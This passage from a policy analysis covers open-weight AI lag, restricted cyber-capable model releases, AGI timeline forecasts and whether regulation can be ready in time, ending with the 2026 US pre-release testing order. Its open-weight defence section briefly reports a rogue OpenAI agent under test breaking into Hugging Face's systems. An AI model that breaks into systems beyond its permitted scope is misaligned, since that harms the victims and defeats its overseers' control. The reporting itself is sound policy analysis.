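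Her main reason is that matching any given level of ability gets much cheaper each year, even though training the best model gets more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A government that wanted to keep a fixed capability away from everyone would therefore have to watch more people and more ordinary equipment every year.

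Toner still sees value in delaying open releases, because a delay makes the buffer longer. Forecasting can lengthen it too, because people who clearly see a capability coming can start preparing before any model has it. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

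Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by where they interrupt the harm. In their example of an attack on essential infrastructure, better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them across borders make the attack harder or riskier to attempt. Finding and repairing software flaws makes it less likely to succeed. Backup power in hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid limit the damage if it succeeds.

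Neither work sets a timetable for such measures. The table roughly groups some of them by how much people would have to build, test or install.

| Threat | Could begin to help within months | Would probably take years |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Scanning important code with the best models, sharing information about attacks, repair drills | Overhauling security at hospitals and utilities, building backup systems |
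| Biological attack | Stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders at suppliers that already cooperate | Broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine, wider disease monitoring |

Even the quick measures need money and somebody to take charge. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act to reduce the harm from smoking after people widely understood it. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She writes that societies have adapted to dangerous tools before but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

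### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately created a buffer by giving selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, instead of selling it to the public. The scheme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws in their own software first. Mythos Preview could find software flaws and write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing.

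A study of 13 large American firms in the scheme, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, suggests that they used the time to find more flaws. According to a social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report from November 2026, the study compared these firms with 267 Chinese technology companies that had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. Their own security teams had been finding about four a month, and this rose to 32.

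The Chinese companies may be a poor comparison, because they differ from the 13 in many other ways. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the gain was only about 40 per cent. Anthropic had also chosen the participants, and a count of disclosed flaws does not show how serious they were. Even so, 40 per cent is a substantial gain for a few months' work. Some of the benefit may have spread, since outside researchers who had earned rewards for finding flaws in the 13 firms' code moved on to other companies' software.

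Finding a software flaw protects users only once the developer writes a fix and they install it. A published fix can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, used published security fixes for Firefox to build working exploits before users received the updates containing those fixes. Software companies can shorten this wait by shipping updates faster, but a hospital with old equipment may need much longer to install them.

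### Whether an open equivalent has appeared

If the lag of four to seven months that AISI found is counted from April 2026, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat so large a jump. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, used about 15 cyber tests to estimate how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the earlier trend. The estimate was about seven months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026).

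On that estimate, closed models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026 if they had kept to the trend. Open models following four to seven months behind would reach it between March and June 2027. If open developers can copy a sudden advance as quickly as they copy steady progress, the same lag should be counted from Mythos Preview itself, which gives a much earlier date.

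The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open model in cyber tests, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap suggests that *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature. Uren wrote it before these tests, in June, after cybersecurity agencies in five English-speaking countries warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

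GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, came closer. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that day that nobody had independently verified the scores Z.ai published. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly above the 83.8 per cent that Z.ai gave for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. The result is less impressive than it looks because Mythos Preview had already come close to the maximum that models can achieve on CyberGym, so the test does little to distinguish the strongest ones.

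GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, far below Mythos 5 at 78.0. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 in CAISI's tests, according to the post that Mediafax reproduced. Z.ai and CAISI ran their tests separately, so the scores are not strictly comparable. However, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of its model, gives scores for two other models that are within two points of CAISI's. If its score for GLM-5.3 is equally accurate, an open model was nearly level with Mythos Preview on this test less than five months after the restricted release.

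Epoch's cyber index is less favourable. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models. It was released in August, so by that estimate it matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed as a product.

In November, Mediafax reported a test by the evaluation company Vals in which models attacked two simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the objectives, and a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, completed 81 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder case, where the attacker had to use one company's network to reach another's. DeepSeek's model completed 21 of the 31 objectives there, and OpenAI's completed 27. An attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

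By late November 2026, open models had roughly matched Mythos Preview in finding flaws and had come close in at least one test of exploiting them, but none had been shown to match it across the full range of skills. The simple forecast of August to November was about right for individual skills but too early for the full set. Closed models had also improved. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a stronger cybersecurity model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and again gave selected defenders access first.

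### Why biology needs a longer buffer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a gap of a few months would be far too short in biology. In a 2026 post summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he accepted that open models also help defenders. But he thought attackers had a strong advantage in biology, because a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years even in the best case.

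A software company can write a fix once and send it to every customer, but a new vaccine or drug has to go through trials, and then factories have to make it and health workers have to give it to people. The Covid-19 vaccines show that this can go faster than Amodei allows. Less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials. But researchers had already studied related viruses and the vaccine technology for years, and more than a million people had died by the time Britain authorised it.

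A biological attacker also faces delays that a hacker does not, such as obtaining materials and learning laboratory techniques. A model can explain these steps without making them easy to carry out, so the defences in Toner's list that restrict access to materials could be useful before better vaccines exist.

The length of the buffer in biology is unknown. AISI's figures do not apply to that field, and a model's score on biology questions would be weak evidence of whether a novice could use its help in a laboratory. Filtering the training data, as in the experiments described earlier, might keep some knowledge out of open models for longer. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, and users who run the model themselves can remove the remaining safeguards.

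Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risks of open models to protect its business from cheaper competitors. Amodei denies ever calling for a ban and describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence about how much models help with biological weapons, but it doesn't affect how long vaccines take to develop.

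### Open models in defence

In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. He replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

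The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Delangue. The attacker was a closed model under test, so restricting open models would not have prevented it, and the defenders had a capable model that no supplier could withdraw. But unlike most hospitals, Hugging Face employs people who know how to use such a model. Its experience also does not show how much the open model added to what a closed one could have done, which is the same comparison that marginal risk makes for harms.

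Z.ai makes a broader case for openness, arguing that small security teams and volunteer software projects should have advanced defensive tools too. It has promised to audit some of those projects itself. Project Glasswing began with some of the largest companies in the world, which could already afford good security. Low prices also matter for smaller organisations. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told WIRED that cheap models help companies test and protect their own systems, although attackers benefit from the same prices.

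In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a supporter of open models, publicly reconsidered their risks after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that autumn. He thought the cyber risks of AI had started to become real at that point, but also that the strain on emergency security teams looked like the system working. The disclosures alone don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Each one may mean that a defender found a flaw before any attacker did, but it also shows attackers where to look until everyone has installed the fix.

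Defenders gain most from a capability if they get it some time before attackers do. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which continue to require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Two weeks is enough time to scan some important code, but hardly enough for the companies that use that code to install the fixes.

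## What arrival forecasts say about whether rules can be ready

The time a government has to prepare rules includes the years before a powerful closed model arrives, as well as the few months between that model and its open-weight equivalent. ACS quotes Hall as saying in January 2024 that it would be many years before anyone achieved AGI "in any meaningful way". By late 2026, forecasts for systems of roughly that kind ranged from 2027 to 2098. Forecasters disagreed about the pace of progress, and they were also predicting different events.

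### What forecasters expected when Hall spoke

Hall's view was common at the time. In the same month AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047, 23 years after Hall's remark.

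The same answers gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027. That early date matters to legislators because the EU could not enforce its duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. Researchers also brought their 50 per cent date forward from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart.

The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. In the survey's journal version, Korzekwa and colleagues report a 50 per cent date of 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. That is 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task, even though such machines could presumably do every job.

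Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave much earlier dates. An undated article in The Decoder, apparently from 2023, reports that its users expected a weak form of human-like AI in January 2026 and a stronger form in October 2031. A year earlier, they had expected the stronger form in 2057. The Decoder explains that the stronger system would have to pass as human while a questioner tried to expose it, have expertise in many fields, and control a robot well enough to assemble a car from instructions.

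Hall's "many years" therefore agreed with the researchers' 23 years and, less comfortably, with the eight years or so on Metaculus.

### The forecasts of 2026

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved to 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, says the first round in 2016 gave 2061. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. The forecast date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, to 2098.

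Those answers were already old when they came out, because researchers gave them in December 2024. About 10 per cent of the people invited replied. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts about AGI from April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most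 of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts expected it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, and the superforecasters expected it in 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century. Including that chance, the probability by 2050 is about 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. The date is also for an agreement among panellists, which could come well after the system itself, whereas a regulator needs to know when the system will exist. Asking people what others will say is still a reasonable way to run a survey. According to a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a criticism of the panel's wording, researchers often do this to get more honest answers.

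Metaculus forecasts for general AI have moved later, while the researchers' forecasts have moved earlier. In late July 2026, the Metaculus question list showed August 2028 for the weak form of general AI, about two and a half years later than the date in The Decoder, and October 2032 for the strong form, about one year later.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses humans. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, changed his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all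 its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

One forecasting method that the AI Futures Project has explained extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought AI would make coding about 20 times as fast by the time it could replace all the programmers. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which is a little over four doublings. That would take about 21 months, so AI would reach this point in May 2028.

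The forecast date depends heavily on the starting figure. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whom he suspects of overestimating the speed-up. A study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had found a speed-up of only 4 to 20 per cent, though METR thought this was too low. If the true figure in August were 10 per cent, the same method would give a date of October 2029.

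The group made its largest recent change in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though they considered anything from 1.3 to three times plausible. They guessed that AI had caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November.

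All the group's forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts are about what is technically possible, and assume that no company or government deliberately slows development by much.

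| Forecast | Event | Even odds by | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, answers of December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 5 years earlier than in 2023 |
| Same survey | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | 18 years earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | No earlier date given |
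| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weak general AI | August 2028 | About 2½ years later than around 2023 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | 1 year later |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | AI replaces a company's programmers | Mid-2028 | About 1½ years earlier than in December 2025 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces a company's researchers | 2027 | More than a year earlier than in August |

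### How far to trust these dates

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind the November forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, saying they could help competitors. METR also needs the company's cooperation to get access. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the forecast dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

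Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

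The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked experts how long a task AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours. Because AI had nearly reached the panel's forecast for the next eight months, the panel's date of 2050 is less reassuring.

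However, tests of this kind may overstate how useful AI is in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where research is messier than a test with a clear right answer. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could do reliably grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts had predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published enough, while METR's report covered only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

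80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and concludes that none seems especially reliable. A government therefore cannot safely plan only for the date given by the forecaster it finds most convincing.

### Dangerous capabilities that came before AGI

None of these forecasts gives a date for a capability threshold in cyberattack or biology. A model could pass such a threshold without being able to run a shop or assemble a car, and developers say several models have already passed one.

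OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of concern, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model is rated High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic has a similar scheme, in which higher levels require stronger safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has no power to classify models in this way, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 records when models reached the level of human experts.

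| Date | Field | Reported by | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Biology | Anthropic | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed its third level of safeguards, so applied them |
| July 2025 | Biology | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution |
| December 2025 | Cyberattack | UK institute | First model to complete tasks that usually need over ten years' experience |
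| December 2025 | Biology | UK institute | Models better than PhD-level experts at solving problems in laboratory work |
| February 2026 | Cyberattack | OpenAI | First launch treated as High, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | Cyberattack | OpenAI | First model at Critical, GPT-6 Astra |

Three of the six entries are precautions. The developer could no longer be confident that its model lacked the dangerous capability, but had not shown that the model had it. A legislature that writes an if-then rule has to decide whether such doubt is enough to trigger it. If the legislature requires proof, the rule will take effect later and a harmful release in the meantime will be more likely.

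Developers also define and test most of these levels themselves. They may exaggerate a model's power to impress customers, or understate it to avoid the cost of safeguards. Some levels have not been crossed. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

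The two cyber levels arrived about seven months apart, so a government that waits until developers report one level before drafting a rule for the next would probably be too late.

A third kind of threshold concerns AI's effect on AI research, and crossing it may mean the others are reached sooner. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatic acceleration". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that her colleagues' report suggests the company has already crossed it. OpenAI rated its latest Astra model High for self-improvement in November, according to *2027*, a post on the personal blog The Random Archivist. If AI is speeding up AI research, forecasts based on past progress probably put both dangerous capabilities and AGI too late.

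AI may develop capabilities that no one forecast. In late 2026, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after advances in code-breaking whose details were still unclear. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz took this as a warning that AI will gain abilities people had not considered. An if-then rule covers only the abilities its drafters thought of, unless it lets officials add new ones.

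### Hall's forecast after nearly three years

Whether Hall was wrong about AGI depends on whether it already exists, and researchers disagree about that. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed a small sample of 103 AI researchers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. More than half thought reaching it would take a fundamental discovery.

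Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted in September that Astra might begin the age of AGI, according to a *Bloomberg* report published in Greek by Insider.gr. He was helping to launch the product, so his hint is weak evidence.

Hall's forecast has not failed under the definitions used by the Forecasting Research Institute or the stronger Metaculus question. If "many years" means at least five, nobody can confirm the forecast until January 2029. It would be wrong if AI could automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, which the AI Futures forecasters consider about as likely as not. Hall's condition that AGI be achieved "in any meaningful way" makes the forecast easier to defend, because a critic would have to show more than a high test score.

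Hall's forecast is a much worse guide to when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic applied its stronger biology safeguards 16 months after her remark. OpenAI treated a model as High in cyberattack capability just over two years after the remark, and announced a model rated Critical about seven months after that. Hall was talking about AGI, so she did not predict that these events would take longer. But anyone who used her reassurance to decide when rules would be needed would have planned for the wrong date.

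Hall was partly right that there was time to put regulation in place, though there was less than she implied and governments left much of it unused. Nearly three years have been enough for the EU to begin enforcing duties on developers and for California to pass and apply SB 53. No government began work in January 2024 on tests, testers and a power to delay releases, but one that had done so and moved at California's pace would have finished in late 2025. That is after the first warnings in biology but before OpenAI rated any model High in cyberattack capability.

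### Working out the odds

A government can estimate its chance of having rules ready for a capability that has not yet arrived. The rules will be in time if their lead time is shorter than the time until the capability arrives plus the open-weight lag. The government can estimate the lead time and the lag from the experience described in the two previous sections, and the arrival time from a forecast.

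A median is not enough by itself, because it does not say how the other possible dates are spread around it. The simplest assumption is that arrival is equally likely in every month, given that it has not happened yet. If the median is m months, the chance that the capability is still absent is one half after m months, one quarter after 2m, and 2^(−t/m) after t months. Let L be the lead time and G the lag. A rule that takes longer than the lag is ready only if the capability stays away for at least L − G months, so:

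**chance that rules are ready = 2^(−(L − G)/m)**

Suppose the lag is four months and the government starts in December 2026. Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 is then 19 months away, the later Metaculus date is 70 months away, and mid-2050 is 283 months away. The end of 2027, 13 months away, represents the November forecast of AI that can automate all white-collar work, because 50 per cent is the middle of that forecast's range. The lead times are 12 months, roughly what Britain and the United States needed to set up testing bodies; 23 months, as in California; and 63 months, the time the EU took to begin enforcing its duties on general-purpose models.

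| Median arrival | Months away | Ready if L = 12 | Ready if L = 23 | Ready if L = 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 13 | 65% | 36% | 4% |
| Mid-2028 | 19 | 75% | 50% | 12% |
| October 2032 | 70 | 92% | 83% | 56% |
| Mid-2050 | 283 | 98% | 95% | 87% |

For example, the slowest rule would be ready in time only if the capability took at least 63 − 4 = 59 months to arrive. That is 3.1 times the median wait under Kokotajlo's mid-2028 forecast, so the chance of the rule being ready in time would be 2^(−3.1), or about 12 per cent.

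If the median forecast for AGI is 2028, the choice of rule matters a great deal, because a government that needs five years to prepare will probably be late, while one that needs one year probably will not. The choice makes little difference if AGI is likely to arrive around 2050.

The percentages are less exact than they look. The four medians are for different events, so the rows do not show how much forecasters disagree about any one event. An AI that replaces programmers might not be dangerous to publish, and several dangerous systems could come before the one forecast for 2050. The panel's date also applies only if AGI comes before 2100. If the government counts the remaining 20 per cent as cases in which it has enough time, the 87 per cent rises to about 89.

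The curve is also a simplification, and with a median in mid-2050 it spreads arrival dates more widely than the experts did. It puts the earliest quarter of outcomes before September 2036 and the latest quarter after early 2074, while the experts gave 2039 and 2065. It therefore makes a very early date too likely. With short medians, the curve can be too narrow and make a late date too unlikely. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would not have replaced programmers by January 2035, while the curve with a 2028 median gives about 3 per cent. A rule that takes five years would be more likely to be ready in time on his figures than in the table, though he has since moved his forecast earlier.

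Few governments are starting from nothing. A country that has already completed 40 months of a 63-month process has 23 left. If the median forecast for arrival is mid-2028, that head start raises its chance of being ready in time from 12 per cent to 50. For Britain, which already has testers, the remaining lead time might be closer to California's total lead time than to the EU's.

The formula doesn't help with a capability that a closed model already has, because the arrival time is zero and only the lag is left. If open models trail GPT-6 Astra in cyberattack capability by the four to seven months that the UK institute measured for earlier models, they will match it between January and April 2027. They may well take longer, since that lag may not hold after a sudden jump. Still, a legislature that had not started work by December 2026 could hardly have a law in force by April.

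### What a forecast justifies

People draw three different conclusions from these dates. Hall's own was that a distant arrival leaves time for regulation. This is true only if the government uses the time. With a median in mid-2050, a government that starts its five-year job a year late reduces its chance of being ready only from 87 to 84 per cent, so it will always be tempting to wait another year. And even if it starts at once, it has a 13 per cent chance of being too late on this calculation. In the earlier worked example, a 5 per cent chance of irreversible harm was enough to justify waiting before a release. (The two figures measure different things, since being late does not always lead to harm.)

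The expected wait can also shrink faster than time passes. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years. A minister who had relied on the 2016 survey would have believed in 2024 that 37 years were left, while researchers then expected 18.

Governments should certainly start now, as others conclude from short forecasts, but those forecasts add less to the case than they seem to. A five-year job begun in 2026 could be late even if AGI is expected in the 2030s, so the weak version of the timing argument already gives governments reason to begin. Urgency also doesn't show which rule to adopt, and a rushed rule can fail in court, as OSHA's chemical limits did. At the extreme, Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people.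 The magazine calls such an early date an outlier. If he were right, almost any new law would come too late, and governments would have to act by means other than legislation.

The remaining conclusion is that if arrival is close, full regulation will be late and governments should rely on faster measures or hold releases back. The table supports the first half of this. If the median forecast for arrival is mid-2028, a one-year measure has a 75 per cent chance of being in time, compared with 12 per cent for a five-year one. But a measure that is ready in time is of limited use if it cannot stop the harm. The bodies that Britain and the United States created in about a year could test a model but not delay it, and California's law relies on developers' own plans. A late law would still have some value because it would apply to every later model and to other dangers that have not yet arrived.

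Holding releases back lengthens the lag but doesn't shorten the lead time. With a mid-2028 median, the five-year rule would need a lag of 44 months to have an even chance of being ready, about 40 months more than the current lag. A short delay helps a fast measure much more. If the lag grows from four months to eight, the one-year measure's chance rises from 75 to 86 per cent, while the five-year rule's rises only from 12 to 13. So holding releases back for a few months makes sense if officials are close to finishing something, such as a test or an emergency order, but waiting for a complete regulatory system would take years.

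### The cost of a wrong date

Suppose a government prepares for AGI in 2028 and AGI arrives in 2050. The government will have paid testers for longer than necessary and may have written rules for the wrong kind of system. If it has also held back open models, the public will have gone without some of their benefits for years. Officials who warned of a danger that did not appear when expected may find it harder to get attention for the next one. A legislature can correct most of these mistakes by repealing the rule or reassigning staff, though a licensing scheme might be hard to undo, as Howard warned.

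If the government prepares for a capability to arrive in 2050 and it arrives in 2028, someone may publish the model's weights before anyone has the power to stop them, and a later law cannot recall the weights. Preparing too late is therefore worse than preparing too early if the model turns out to be very harmful. This does not justify every precaution, because some cost far more than others.

Preparation can be justified at a much lower chance of harm than a hold. In the earlier example, a model brought the public a benefit of 1 per period, and a dangerous release did irreversible harm of 30. Suppose that a testing team and a draft law cost 0.1 and would prevent the harm. They are worth having if the chance of needing them is above 0.1 ÷ 30, or about 0.3 per cent. A hold that would also prevent the harm but gives up three periods of benefit loses 3, so the chance has to be above 10 per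 cent. If each measure worked only half the time, both thresholds would double. These numbers are invented, but the comparison explains why someone who expects AGI in 2050 can consistently support preparation now and oppose a long hold.

Mowshowitz, who takes the short forecasts seriously, says a plan is bad if it would take too long for AGI arriving in 2027, and also bad if it would fail should AGI not arrive that year. A government can avoid both problems for part of its work by funding testers now and letting officials delay a release only if the model crosses a stated threshold. If AGI is still decades away, officials will rarely use that power and it will do little harm. If the short forecasts are right, they will at least have the testers and the power to delay while the legislature works on the remaining rules.

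## Ways to hold a release until it has been checked

In 2026 the US government set up a scheme for testing powerful AI models before release, but gave the testers no power to delay a release. Members of Congress then proposed several ways to add that power. Their proposals differ in who tests a model, what happens if it fails and what happens if the testers are late. A late test matters most for open-weight models, because the weights may already be public when the testers find a danger.

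### The federal order of 2 June 2026

President Trump created the scheme with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic intelligence, decides this using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

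Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, though some accounts describe this as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Industry representatives objected that this would slow down their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some pushed for 14 days.

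The order sets no penalty for a bad test result. After the 30 days, the developer can release the model whatever the testers have found, even if they have not finished. A developer that stays out of the scheme does not have to wait. The order also expressly rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licences or permits for publishing a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It would also miss a model whose only dangers were biological, because the tests concern cyberattacks.

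Officials finished the framework in about two months, half the time China needed for its generative AI measures. They could move quickly because the framework requires nothing of developers. A White House official confirmed in early August that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

### The exemption for open-weight models

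News reports differ on what officials said about open-weight models when they explained the framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times says they told leading American companies that the government would not test their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models in general, with the vetting aimed at the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. MacCarthy also understood the exemption to cover American open models.

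These accounts are compatible because an exemption for all open-weight models would include Chinese ones. Neither news report describes an exemption for American models alone. But both rely on unnamed sources, and the White House had not published the text.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption by arguing that a closed model is a definite product under its developer's control, whereas an open-weight model no longer is once it is published. But before publication, an open-weight model is just as definite, and testers can examine that version and put it through the kind of hostile training that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

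MacCarthy wants the review to include open models. He discusses a related objection that testing their safeguards is pointless because attackers will remove them. He cites an experiment in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and got an answer. The example does not establish that the instructions would have worked, but it is a good reason to test what a model can do without its safeguards. A review can do this as easily for an open model as for a closed one.

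A stronger defence of the exemption is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so officials who test closed models can warn people a few months before open models catch up. This works only if the closed developer volunteers its model and no open developer reaches the same capabilities first. Even then, officials would have no way to hold back the open model.

### A compulsory review with a deadline

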